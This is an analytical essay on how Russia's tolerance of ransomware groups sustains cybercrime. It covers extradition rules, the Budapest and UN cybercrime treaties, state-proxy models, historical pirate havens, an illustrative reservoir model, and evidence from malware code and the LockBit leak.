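# State tolerance of cybercriminals and the persistence of cybercrime

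## What a cybercrime safe haven is and what it is said to cause

A cybercrime safe haven is a country from which criminals can attack people abroad with little risk of prosecution or extradition. Writers most often mean Russia. In an October 2025 article for Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, called Russia the biggest single source of cybercrime and said that LockBit, Conti, REvil and most other major ransomware groups had links to it. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many groups also steal the data and threaten to publish it. The usual account is that Russian authorities refuse to extradite these groups' members, sometimes make use of the groups, and leave them alone as long as they spare Russian targets. A broader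 thesis based on this account is that the arrangement made cybercrime impossible to eradicate, and that governments and firms then learned to live with it.

The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a company that moves fuel from Texas to the east coast of the United States, is a well-known example of this arrangement. On 7 May staff found a ransom note on a company computer. The attacker had used a leaked password to log in to a remote-access account. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI attributed the ransomware to a group called DarkSide. President Biden said that the criminals probably lived in Russia and that he did not believe the Russian government was involved.

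American investigators traced the bitcoin along its public ledger and in June seized 63.7 of the 75 coins. But to search a flat in Russia, take a laptop or hold a suspect, they needed Russian officers acting under Russian law, since an American warrant has no force there. In January 2022 Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, detained members of another group, REvil, and an American official said that one of them was behind the Colonial attack. Russian authorities still controlled every further step, including what to charge him with and whether to use the American evidence.

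### How the business works

DarkSide ran a ransomware-as-a-service operation. In this model, operators write the encrypting software and maintain the payment page and the leak site, where the group names victims and publishes stolen data. An affiliate finds a victim, breaks into the network (often with a password bought from another criminal), copies data that looks valuable and runs the operators' program. The victim pays in cryptocurrency, and the operators and affiliate split the money. DarkSide's operators took a quarter of small ransoms and a tenth of the largest. The United States recovered 85 per cent of the coins from the Colonial payment, which fits an affiliate's share.

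This division of labour complicates policing. The operator never has to access the victim's network, and operator and affiliate need not know each other's names or live in the same country. A group that loses an affiliate can recruit another, and one that attracts too much attention can close and reopen under a new name. DarkSide announced its closure within about a week of the Colonial attack. Many operators also forbid affiliates to attack Russia and its neighbours, and some build this rule into the software.

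### Extradition and the duty to prosecute

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial, usually under a treaty. The requesting state sends its case, and the other state's authorities check that the act is a crime in both countries, that it is serious enough, and that no ground for refusal applies. Without a treaty, a state may still surrender a suspect but has no duty to. The United States and Russia have no extradition treaty.

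Article 61 of the Russian constitution also forbids the extradition of Russian citizens to any country. Germany's constitution contains the same rule, with exceptions for other EU states and international courts, and France and Brazil also generally refuse to extradite their own citizens to the United States. The accepted remedy is to try the suspect at home. A German who encrypts the files of a hospital in Ohio will probably never be tried in the United States, but he can expect the German police to pursue him.

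If the usual account is right, Russia is a haven because so little happens after it refuses to extradite someone. The constitutional bar on extradition does not make it one. Russia's criminal code punishes making and spreading malicious software, and Seger writes in Just Security that Russia never needed a treaty to act against criminals on its own soil.

### The Budapest Convention

Treaties can still narrow the gap. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Parties to the convention agree to outlaw the same computer crimes, preserve electronic evidence for one another and treat those crimes as extraditable. A party that refuses extradition only because the suspect is its citizen must, if asked, put the case before its own prosecutors and report the outcome.

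The Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Kazakhstan ratified it in October, as Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026) reported. Kazakhstan and Russia both belong to the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russia helped draft the treaty while it belonged to the Council of Europe but was the only member never to sign it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes.

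Russia's stated objection to the Budapest treaty was Article 32, which in some circumstances lets investigators in one country obtain data stored in another without going through the second country's government. Russian diplomats called this a threat to sovereignty. Seger replies that G8 ministers had agreed on the provision in Moscow in October 1999. He thinks the real reasons were that most parties did not share Russia's wish for state control of information and that Russia had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger spent years working for the treaty and is hardly neutral about Russian motives, but the Moscow meeting does make the official explanation less convincing. Signing would not necessarily have reduced attacks from Russia. Researchers have measured a drop in some attacks after other countries joined, but most of those countries wanted the treaty to work.

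### The UN convention

Russia's alternative was a United Nations treaty, and the General Assembly began the process in 2019 on a Russian proposal. The Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024). The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

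That is some way off. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its later updates list 95 signatories up to late September 2026, including the European Union, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) still gave the same totals in early November. China, Iran, North Korea, Britain, Germany and India have signed; the United States does not appear on the list. Russia signed on the first day but has not ratified. An official of its prosecutor general's office said in October that the domestic procedures were under way, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Meduza expects the treaty to reach the Russian parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose content nobody outside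 the government yet knows.

The convention does contain a duty to extradite or prosecute. Under Article 37(11), in the text that the Council of the European Union published, a state that refuses to extradite a suspect must submit the case to its own authorities "for the purpose of prosecution". Several conditions limit this:

- The duty arises only if the suspect's nationality is the sole ground for refusal. A state that cites some other ground as well falls outside the paragraph.
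- The requesting state has to ask for the prosecution.
- The duty is to submit the case, and prosecutors may then drop it, provided they treat it as they would a comparable domestic offence.
- The paragraph does not require the refusing state to report how the case ended, as the Budapest treaty does.

A state can easily find other grounds for refusing extradition. Article 37(8) makes extradition subject to the requested state's domestic law, and Article 37(15) removes any obligation to extradite if that state has substantial grounds to believe that the request is really meant to punish someone for their nationality or political opinions. Democracies need that clause to protect dissidents, but Russia could invoke it for a hacker it chose to present as a victim of anti-Russian feeling.

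Requests for evidence meet a similar obstacle, because Article 40(21) lets a state refuse legal assistance that it considers likely to harm its "sovereignty, security, *ordre public* or other essential interests". *The First Global Treaty against Cybercrime*, an article published by the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh in defence of the Russian position, argues that the human-rights safeguards Western states insisted on were unnecessary, because under Article 40(21) "there is no need to look for acceptable reasons for refusing the requested assistance". It also describes a draft Russian law that would stop Russian internet providers from directly answering foreign requests for data.

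A state that thinks Russia is breaking the UN Cybercrime Convention might eventually take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, after negotiation and an attempt at arbitration. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* raises this possibility, which does not exist under the Budapest treaty because Russia never joined. But all three states that have ratified the UN convention so far opted out of the court clause, and Russia could do the same.

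The amendments under discussion also look unlikely to help. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russian and Chinese proposals for an additional protocol that would mostly add offences. Russia's list includes terrorism, extremism and offences over historical content, and its proposal would also widen investigators' powers. The paper reports no proposal for a stricter duty to prosecute hackers. Seger's forecast that the convention will have little effect on Russian cybercrime seems reasonable, judging by the text alone.

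### Tolerance, incapacity and direction

If the law leaves the decision to Moscow, much depends on the relationship between Russian officials and criminals. *Dark Covenant* (2021), a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, sorts their connections into three kinds.

A direct link connects a state institution to an identifiable criminal. Recorded Future's main example is Dmitry Dokuchaev, who dealt in stolen payment cards before the FSB reportedly recruited him under threat of prosecution. He became an FSB major, and in 2017 American prosecutors charged him over the theft of data from Yahoo. In an indirect affiliation, investigators cannot establish such a link but see clear signs that the state is using criminal resources. The example is GameOver Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that the Russian government probably used for espionage. In a tacit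 agreement, there is no direct or indirect link, but the crime's targets or timing suit Russian interests and the Kremlin deliberately ignores it.

These categories are useful, but a group's placement depends partly on how much evidence there is of its ties to the state. A group classed as indirectly affiliated may have direct ties that nobody has documented yet. The tacit agreement category covers only cases in which the state benefits in some way. In 2009 a crew that included Maksim Yakubets, later the head of the group Evil Corp, reportedly stole $415,000 from the treasury of Bullitt County, Kentucky. The theft served no obvious Russian strategic goal. A government may leave such people alone simply because it gains nothing by pursuing them.

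From here on, "tolerance" covers both situations and means a state's choice not to act against criminals it could act against. It differs from incapacity, where the police lack the skill, money or control of territory to act, and from direction, where officials order the crime. These differences matter in practice because foreign pressure can change a state's choice but will not give the police what they lack, and because attacks ordered by officials should be compared with espionage or sabotage.

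Recorded Future asserts that the Russian state can see many of the cybercriminals' resources through its surveillance and could shut them down if it wished. Some of the cases it describes support this. The Lurk group mostly robbed victims inside Russia, and its leader was under arrest by 2016. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, recalled that when Americans gave the Russians the name of a suspect, the person would vanish and later turn up working for the Russian government. "We basically helped the FSB identify talent", he said. This is one official's recollection and he named nobody, but if it is accurate, the FSB was able to find these people.

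Other testimony suggests that the FSB's abilities were limited. In the early 2010s Sergei Mikhailov, then deputy head of its information security centre, told a Recorded Future source that the service had too few technical experts and relied on informants to follow the criminal forums, though he had an obvious interest in playing down what it could do. Still, finding a man whom the FBI has already named is much easier than suppressing a whole trade. There is fairly good evidence that Russia could find such a man, but the claim that it could suppress the trade rests mainly on Recorded Future's judgement.

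Seger's conclusion about state direction goes further than his evidence. He distinguishes attacks by Russian security agencies, work the state passes to outside criminals, and groups it merely tolerates, but then concludes that all of them appear to have merged into one network under the regime's overall direction. Recorded Future, which looked at many of the same people, describes the ties as diffuse and fluid. A group that chooses its own victims and keeps its own profits is not under state direction in any ordinary sense, even if it takes care not to annoy the FSB.

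### Endemic, controlled, eradicated

The larger thesis uses terms from medicine. A disease is endemic when it persists at a level that people manage but do not reduce to zero. Controlling it means keeping it at a tolerable level with measures that have to continue. Eradicating it means reducing it to zero everywhere, permanently, after which the measures can stop. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries then gave up routine vaccination. Polio disappeared from most of the world but kept circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and in 2021 a strain from Pakistan paralysed a child in Malawi. Epidemiologists use the term "reservoir" for a place where an infection survives and from which it can return. According to the thesis, Russia is such a reservoir for cybercrime.

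The comparison has limits. Criminals can respond to enforcement by moving to another country, another kind of victim or another method, which criminologists call displacement. No state has eradicated fraud, theft or extortion, even where police try hard, so anyone who claims that cybercrime was eradicable has to explain why it differs from other crimes for profit. A more modest target, such as making ransomware too risky to run as a large business, would count as control rather than eradication.

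### Three claims to test

Taken apart, the thesis contains three claims:

1. Tolerance keeps groups based in the haven alive.
2. Without tolerance, cybercrime could have been eradicated.
3. The failure to eradicate it made people accept it.

The claim about survival is the easiest to test. If it is right, haven-based groups should avoid victims whose complaints would prompt the local police to act, and their leaders should stay free longer than similar criminals elsewhere. Attacks should fall when the sheltering government cracks down and recover when it stops. If attacks continue unchanged through a serious crackdown, something other than tolerance is sustaining them, perhaps cheap tools or badly defended victims.

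The claim about eradication needs much stronger evidence, because it concerns a world that nobody has observed. Besides showing that tolerance helps Russian groups, one would have to show that their business would not have moved to other countries without that tolerance, and that countries with willing police have come close to eliminating cybercrime themselves. The claim could easily be false even if the claim about survival is true.

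Acceptance consists of what people believe and do, so the evidence for it has to come from budgets, insurance policies, decisions to pay and official strategies. The evidence must also show that safe havens contributed to that acceptance, since firms have long treated shoplifting and card fraud as a cost of business even though no foreign government was to blame. This claim does not depend on the one about eradication. A finance director who believes that nobody will ever arrest the attackers may budget for the next ransom whether or not she is right.

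## Why a state would tolerate cybercriminals, and why that would keep the crime alive

### The offender's choice

Economists usually model crime for profit as a calculation. A criminal attacks if the expected gain is larger than the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. For a ransomware affiliate this might look like:

*qB − c > pS*

*B* is his share of the ransom, *q* is the chance that the victim pays, *c* is the cost of carrying out the attack, *p* is the chance of punishment, and *S* is the severity of the punishment, expressed in money.

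Suppose, using invented numbers, that the affiliate expects to clear $40,000 from an attack and would pay $1 million to stay out of prison. The attack is worth making as long as *p* is below 4 per cent. If he lives in a haven such as Russia, *p* might be 0.1 per cent for an American victim and 30 per cent for a Russian one. The expected punishment is then $1,000 for the American attack and $300,000 for the Russian one. He will attack the American company and leave the Russian one alone, even if he isn't patriotic and nobody has ordered him to. If the United States doubles the prison term, the expected punishment for the American attack rises by only $1,000.

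Fortune (2021) quoted Karen Kazaryan, head of the Internet Research Institute in Moscow, on how Russian authorities see it: "If you steal something from Americans, that's fine." The Center for Internet Security's *From Russia…With Love?* cites the researcher James Lewis, who says criminals are also expected to share the money with the local FSB and do it a favour when asked. In the formula, these obligations raise *c*, and criminals accept them in exchange for a low *p*.

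The protection also ends at the border. *Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Russian police left Vladimir Drinkman alone, but Dutch police arrested him in 2012 while he was on holiday in Amsterdam. A careful offender can avoid that risk by staying in the country that tolerates him.

A haven is only one reason to become a cybercriminal, though. Maurer, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that former Soviet states produce many good programmers and have too few good jobs for them. When he wrote, a government cybersecurity job in Ukraine paid someone in their twenties roughly $3,000 a year. It would take a much higher *p* to deter an offender with so little to lose. If poor job prospects explain most cybercrime, prosecution would reduce it less than the haven argument suggests.

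A criminal's expected gain also matters. *What drives cybercrime?* (Overvest and Straathof, 2015) models attacks that flood a website with traffic until nobody can reach it. In the model, a hacker attacks if the expected return exceeds the effort, and there is no term for punishment. Estimates from about 14,900 attacks in 2013 and 2014 suggest that 10 per cent more internet users worldwide would mean about 8 per cent more attacks, and that countries which trade more with each other also see more attacks between them. The data recorded the location of the hijacked computers, which may be far from the hacker, so they can't show how hackers respond to their local police. But the study does suggest that criminals go where the targets are, so a long list of American victims would be unsurprising even without a haven. It is more revealing when nobody robs Russian companies that would be worth robbing.

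### What the state gains

A state that tolerates cybercriminals gains a supply of skilled people whom it does not have to train or pay. Maurer calls them a pool of potential proxies, meaning outsiders who could carry out attacks that benefit the state. Tolerance also gives the security services a hold over these people. Hacking is still illegal in Russia, so the FSB can arrest any criminal it has so far left alone. Maurer quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a former KGB officer, as saying that one hacker he knew had to choose between prison and working for the FSB. A state that legalised hacking foreigners could no longer threaten hackers with arrest for it.

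Another gain is deniability. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, lists the usual reasons for using proxies: to escape international law, to hide who is responsible and to fight when there is little public support for war. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article on the website of Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, notes that people normally delegate a task because the agent is better at it, but military and intelligence agencies are often better hackers than any gang. It concludes that a state which delegates attacks must have some other reason. This difficulty mostly disappears when a state merely tolerates a gang, because the state need not ask it to do anything and can ignore it for years before calling on it once.

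Money is harder to assess as a motive for tolerance. Group-IB, a security company then based in Moscow, put the Russian cybercrime market at $2.3 billion by 2014, according to Maurer. In *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (2015), the political scientist Florian Egloff argues that a state which can steer criminals towards foreign targets may decide that the revenue they bring into the country makes them an acceptable evil, at least for a time. Fortune, however, found no indication that Russia's government, unlike North Korea's, benefits directly from ransomware.

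If Lewis is right, some of the money goes to individual officers. A policy can do Russia more harm than good and still survive if the people who would have to end it profit from it. In that case, foreign governments that threaten the Kremlin may be pressuring the wrong people.

Finally, a state that shelters cybercriminals can offer to arrest them in exchange for concessions from other countries, which a state that routinely prosecutes hackers cannot do. Nershi and Grossman (2022), in *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, note that many observers saw Russia's only arrests of ransomware criminals up to then as an attempt to gain leverage over Western countries before the invasion of Ukraine.

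### What the state risks

A government has to weigh these gains against sanctions, diplomatic disputes and the chance that the criminals turn on its own citizens. The ban on domestic targets is an easy way to reduce that last risk but cannot eliminate it, since criminals make mistakes and malicious software spreads. Egloff expected Russia to take more interest in a crackdown if attacks on Russian companies became more frequent.

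A gang can also draw the state that tolerates it into a dispute the state did not choose, as DarkSide did when its affiliate attacked a fuel pipeline. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, reports Maurer's view that states should want tighter control over their proxies because of this risk and because the tools can spread to other people.

Legitimate businesses may also suffer. OODA Loop's *What Kleptocratic Support for Cybercriminals Means for Russian Cybersecurity Services* argues that the state's collaboration with criminals has mostly hurt Kaspersky, the Russian security company. It also cites a warning from Ruslan Stoyanov, Kaspersky's former head of investigations, that protection at home may embolden hackers to steal abroad.

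Outsiders can try to increase the penalties for tolerating hackers. Maurer thinks that serious consequences would lead governments to control hackers more tightly, but that small ones would probably just lead hackers to spend a little more on hiding their tracks. Russia's economy has already been under heavy sanctions since 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, and handing over a few hackers would not lift them. Another sanction for sheltering ransomware groups would add little. On this reasoning, Russian tolerance should have become harder to change after the invasion, even if its benefits stayed the same.

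### Is there an exchange?

Nershi and Grossman argue that ransomware groups run their own businesses and occasionally do favours for the Russian government. The government offers them safety from prosecution in return, and gains deniability. The evidence includes leaked chats from the group Conti and data on 4,194 victims of 55 groups between May 2019 and May 2022.

They reasoned that if the Russian state lent resources to groups based in Russia, those groups would attack wealthier companies than other groups did, but they found no reliable difference in victims' assets. They also expected Russia-based groups to attack more in the months before elections in Western democracies, and the data supported this. In the three months before a vote, these groups made about 0.42 more attacks per country per day than at other times. The increase for other groups was smaller and not statistically significant.

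This is weaker evidence of political motives than it sounds. In the final month before an election, the estimated increase was 0.27 attacks a day for Russia-based groups and 0.21 for the others. The estimates are close, and the second was just too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison group also included gangs of unknown origin, some of which may have been Russian. There were only five elections, and in one of them, Italy's presidential election of January 2022, only parliamentarians and regional delegates voted. An exchange of safety for favours remains plausible, but the chats are much stronger evidence for it than the timing of attacks.

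### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) offers a more general account of how states deal with proxies. It distinguishes three relationships, which Weber summarises:

- **Delegation:** the state hands a task to a proxy under its effective control. The main example is the American government's use of contractors such as Raytheon.
- **Orchestration:** the state gives money or logistical help to a group that shares its ideology and goals. Since 2012 Iran has done this with students who used to act independently.
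- **Sanctioning:** the state ignores what a group is doing, and its inaction makes the activity possible. Maurer thinks this is the usual relationship in the former Soviet Union.

"Sanctioning" here means permitting, not imposing economic sanctions. It is narrower than tolerance because, like the tacit agreements Recorded Future describes, it covers only groups whose operations benefit the state.

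A state's relationship with its hackers can change. On Maurer's account, China mostly sanctioned its hackers under Jiang Zemin, orchestrated them under Hu Jintao and came to rely on delegation under Xi Jinping. China took about twenty years to bring its hackers under control, so a loose arrangement need not be permanent. Foreign victims gained little from the change, however, because the hackers kept hacking, now for the state. Russia can also tighten its hold for a short time. Maurer coined the phrase "Blitz Orchestration" for the rapid mobilisation of hackers against Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

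Real cases are hard to classify. Weber doubts that delegation and orchestration are as distinct as Maurer suggests, because American contractors need citizenship and security clearances and so probably also share their employer's outlook. Sherman, in *Untangling the Russian web*, complains that phrases like "Russian cyberattack" obscure a mix of front companies, patriotic hackers and criminals with varying degrees of state support.

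Maurer also attributes state tolerance sometimes to unwillingness and sometimes to weakness. He writes that Russia can enforce the law when it chooses, and mentions eight men whom Russian police arrested in 2012 over the theft of some $4 million from several dozen banks, some of them Russian. Yet he presents the whole region as a warning about what happens when a state weakens or collapses. One of his cases is Dmitry Golubov, a Ukrainian accused of card fraud, who left prison after two politicians persuaded a judge to drop the case. That looks more like corruption than national policy. If this kind of weakness is the main cause, what the state stands to gain or lose matters less, because its leaders aren't really making the choice.

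### Pirates and privateers

Egloff compares cyberspace to the sea between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. A privateer was a privately owned ship (or its captain) with a government licence to attack enemy vessels in wartime. A pirate did the same without one. Henry III of England issued the first privateering licences in 1243 and claimed half the profits.

Egloff compares hackers who attack foreign targets in a state's interest to privateers, and ordinary cybercriminals to pirates. *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (Egloff, 2018) classes Evgeniy Bogachev, whom American prosecutors accuse of running the GameOver Zeus network, as both. Most ransomware groups look more like pirates in a friendly port. The authorities leave them alone, but have not licensed them and take no official share of the proceeds.

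Some of the ports that welcomed pirates in the 1690s were English. Many pirates in the Indian Ocean had set out from North America under the pretense of privateering against France. Whig politicians in London discreetly encouraged them, and colonial merchants bought their loot. This suited England until the pirate Henry Avery robbed a pilgrim ship belonging to the Mughal emperor of India. The emperor threatened to shut down European trade and made the English, Dutch and French pay for the losses and protect the pilgrims.

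The East India Company, whose profits depended on that trade, took its complaints to London. William Kidd suffered from the change of mood. He had sailed with the backing of powerful Whig lords and a licence to attack pirates and French ships. After he seized the *Quedah Merchant*, whose cargo belonged to someone close to the Mughal court, the company pressed for his prosecution, his backers abandoned him, and he was hanged in London as a pirate. Egloff notes that the authorities often ignored similar attacks on rivals' merchants. Their attitude changed because such attacks had become more costly to England.

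Britain then worked for several decades to shut down the havens. It pardoned pirates who surrendered, reformed colonial law to close the markets for stolen goods and sent the navy to destroy pirate bases. Because colonial courts had close ties to the pirates and London was too far away to hold the trials, admiralty courts under English judges began to try pirates in the colonies. The government also replaced governors who would not cooperate. European states gradually stopped protecting their own pirates abroad. Britain did not intervene, for example, when the French hanged the English pirate Edward Lowe in Martinique.

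Licensed privateering lasted much longer and ended through a bargain. At the Congress of Paris in 1856, France wanted protection for neutral trade and Britain wanted privateers off the sea. Britain's prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had explained in a letter that April that privateering was most inconvenient to the country with the most merchant ships and least useful to the one with the largest navy, and that Britain was both. The parties agreed to close their ports to privateers, who could then sell captured ships only at home. This made the business practically impossible, even though the United States had not joined.

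### Does the comparison hold?

Egloff seems right that an international regime against cybercrime will not work well as long as governments want to keep the option of using criminals against their rivals. Many people want to keep that option, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* proposes that the United States revive privateering. Egloff also shows why such policies are hard to give up. In the age of privateering, sailors had trained for raiding, investors had paid for the ships and officials had come to expect their share. When a war ended, privateers joined the navy or turned to piracy. Russia would probably face the same problem if it stopped tolerating cybercriminals, because the hackers would still have their skills and few legal jobs that paid as well.

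But the way the pirate havens closed offers little practical guidance for Russia. London had authority over Jamaica and New York and could replace their governors, but no foreign government can replace the head of the FSB in a Russian region. Pirates also had to sail out and risk meeting a warship, and any country that caught them on the high seas could try them. A hacker works from a flat under the protection of his own state, and other countries cannot arrest him while he stays there.

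Stopping foreign cryptocurrency exchanges and server companies from serving criminals is a rough modern equivalent of the port closures of 1856. These measures might hurt a good deal, but they would hurt less than the port closures did, because a criminal can receive a ransom without carrying anything into port and can spend it in Russia.

Egloff rejects the abolition of privateering as a model for the present, because Britain dominated the sea in 1856, while no state dominates cyberspace or protects everyone who uses it. He thinks the late sixteenth and late seventeenth centuries are closer matches, when states were still building navies and often found raiders useful. If he is right, the history suggests that havens close when sheltering raiders threatens something the host values more, but it gives no reason to expect that soon. Piracy also continued after privateering was abolished. In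 the 2000s, pirates operating from a coast that no government controlled were still hijacking ships off Somalia.

### A reservoir model

The simple equations that epidemiologists use for disease reservoirs can also describe criminal groups. The numbers here are illustrative and nobody has estimated them from data.

Let *N* be the number of groups in a country. They multiply at a rate *r* as members split off and newcomers copy them, up to a ceiling *K* set by the supply of profitable victims. Police and other causes remove them at a rate *e*. The change in numbers per year is:

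*dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − eN*

Setting this to zero gives a stable number of *K(1 − e/r)* groups if *e* is smaller than *r*. If *e* is larger, the groups die out.

If *r* = 0.5 and a haven has *e* = 0.1, the number of groups settles at 0.8*K*, or 80 if *K* is 100. In a country whose police cooperate, *e* might be 0.6. Starting from 80 groups, with the same *r* and *K*, that country would have about 20 after five years and fewer than one after 28 years. Even successful enforcement takes a long time to eliminate the groups, because removal only slightly outpaces growth.

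New arrivals from the haven keep the cooperating country's population of cybercriminal groups from dying out. Suppose two groups arrive each year, perhaps because operators in the haven recruit local affiliates who then start out on their own. When numbers are small and crowding is negligible, the population would otherwise shrink by a tenth each year, so two arrivals a year sustain about 20 groups (2 divided by 0.1). With crowding and a ceiling of 100 groups, the figure is about 12. Better policing can reduce it further, but never to zero while the arrivals continue.

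The disease comparison understates the harm, because a virus has to reach Ohio to infect anyone there, while a ransomware group can attack Ohio from Moscow. Americans are exposed to the haven's 80 groups as well as the 12 or 20 nearer home.

So far the model supports the thesis, but a small change to it gives a very different result. Suppose two havens, each with *e* = 0.1, have groups that compete for the same foreign victims under a single ceiling. Together the groups settle at 0.8*K*. If one government cracks down and raises *e* to 0.6, its groups die out, and those in the other haven grow until the total is again 0.8*K*. The crackdown reduces cybercrime for some years, but not permanently. If each haven had its own supply of victims, the total would fall by half. Whether ending Russian tolerance would have ended cybercrime therefore depends on how easily groups elsewhere could take over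 the business, and answering that requires evidence on displacement.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats *r* as fixed, although fewer ransom payments would slow growth, and better backups and security would lower both *r* and *K*. If defenders pushed *r* below 0.1, groups would die out even in the haven, without any Russian arrests. The model also counts a gang that renames itself as one death and one birth, and it counts a pair of amateurs as one group, the same as Conti. It holds *e* constant, although a government may well crack down once the gangs become too embarrassing.

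### What would count for and against the three claims

A fall in attacks during a crackdown would support the claim that state tolerance keeps cybercrime alive, but firms improving their backups at the same time could also explain it. The observations in the table are more useful because the rival explanations would lead us to expect different results.

| Claim | Observations in favour | Observations against |
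|---|---|---|
| Tolerance keeps haven-based groups alive | Groups spare local companies that are as rich and as badly defended as their foreign victims. Police arrest known hackers who rob locals and leave alone equally well-known hackers who rob foreigners. | Groups spare local companies only because these are poor or do not pay. Similar groups last just as long in countries where police pursue them. |
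| Without tolerance, cybercrime could have been eradicated | After a haven closes, attacks stay down worldwide. Countries with willing police have almost no home-grown groups, and the few they have depend on people or services in a haven. | Groups elsewhere take over the victims. Home-grown cybercrime persists in countries with capable, willing police and no link to a haven. |
| The failure to eradicate it made people accept it | Executives, insurers and officials give the attackers' immunity as a reason for budgeting for losses. They tolerate more loss from offenders nobody can arrest than from equally costly offenders within reach. | People accept domestic fraud just as readily. Firms refuse to pay and governments spend more on disrupting the gangs while the havens remain open. |

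## What malware code, victim lists and ransom payments show

Researchers can check whether groups based in Russia spare local victims, even without access to Russian police files. The groups leave traces in their software, the lists of victims they publish and the public record of bitcoin payments.

### The language check

Many ransomware programs start by checking the computer's language settings. Windows gives each keyboard layout a code, and the code for Russian is 419. The program compares the installed layouts with its author's list, and if it finds a match, it exits without encrypting anything. This check is a common way of applying the CIS exclusion, a rule against attacking Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States.

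Nershi and Grossman reprint the list from one strain. Most of its 17 entries are languages of former Soviet republics, including Ukrainian and Georgian, although Georgia left the Commonwealth in 2009. The list also includes Tatar, a regional language of Russia. The only entry from outside the former Soviet Union is Syrian Arabic, and Syria's government at the time depended on Russian military support. Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian are missing. The list therefore matches neither the membership of the Commonwealth nor the old Soviet border.

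Russian protection does not easily explain the Ukrainian entry, because Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014 and Ukrainian police had helped foreign investigators arrest ransomware suspects. Some of the people behind such programs may have lived in Ukraine and not wanted the Ukrainian police after them either. Or the author may have copied the list from older malware without much thought.

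The check is crude because it detects a computer's keyboard layouts, not who owns it. It would spare an accountant in New Jersey who types in Russian, but not the foreign branch of a Russian company whose computers have only English layouts. In 2021 some security writers recommended adding a Russian keyboard to Windows as an easy precaution. The check also takes criminals almost no effort to include, and anyone who copies the code copies the list of exempt layouts with it. It is therefore weak evidence of where a gang is, though whoever first wrote it must have thought it was worth including.

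*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) cites the security writer Bruce Schneier for the claim that Russian authorities do not investigate a cybercrime until a Russian person or company files a formal complaint. If that is right, gangs may spare Russians partly to avoid the complaint that would usually start a case against them.

### Rules for affiliates

Operators also put the exclusion into their terms for affiliates. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) counted at least 21 new ransomware-as-a-service programmes that had advertised openly for affiliates since May 2024. It also reports that operators forbade attacks on the BRICS countries as well as the CIS over the same period. BRICS is a diplomatic group, and the report lists its protected members as Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United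 Arab Emirates.

Recorded Future thinks the wider ban follows the political limits of Russian protection, since a gang that attacks Russia's friends might lose its cover at home. That would go well beyond the complaint rule, because a hospital in São Paulo cannot start a Russian criminal case by itself, and its complaint would matter only if the Russian government chose to care about it. But hackers who travel to some of these countries could also be arrested there, which gives someone who holidays in Dubai a personal reason not to attack Emirati companies.

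It is unclear how common the BRICS rule is, because Recorded Future describes it without counting the programmes that have it. Only data on victims could show whether affiliates obey it. Operators also restrict targets for reasons that have little to do with Moscow. Two programmes, Anubis and PlayBoy, put non-profit organisations, healthcare and government bodies off limits, and some operators require affiliates to demand at least $50,000 from each victim. A gang may avoid a target because it would attract too much attention or pay too little.

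### Two victims LockBit did not want

A leak from LockBit, one of the largest ransomware operations, is rare evidence of what happened when somebody broke the rule. In May 2025 an unknown hacker published the database behind the website that LockBit's affiliates used to manage their attacks. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the data, which run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 and include 75 user accounts and 208 negotiation chats. In many of the chats, the victim never wrote anything.

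LockBit's affiliates usually bargained hard. They searched the stolen files for insurance contracts and bank statements, then told victims that the insurer would cover the ransom. But in two cases, one involving a Russian organisation and the other a Russian speaker, the affiliate referred the matter to LockBit's administrator, who offered a free decryptor, the program that unlocks the files. He also claimed that an infiltrator, not the group, had carried out the attack. In one case he said somebody had altered the key by hand so that decryption would fail. The victims said the decryptor did not work.

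The infiltrator may have existed. Police from a dozen countries had seized LockBit's servers in 2024, and provoking the Russian authorities would have been another way to hurt the group. LockBit had also started admitting affiliates for $777, and the database labels 62 of the 75 users "newbie", so the administrator probably knew little about most of them. One other account is labelled "ru target" and may belong to whoever attacked the Russians. The story could equally be an excuse for a careless newcomer.

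Whichever it was, the administrator offered to give up the ransom and took some trouble to deny responsibility. These are only two cases, and the second victim may not have been in Russia. Still, they are better evidence than a rule in an advertisement, because obeying the rule cost the group money.

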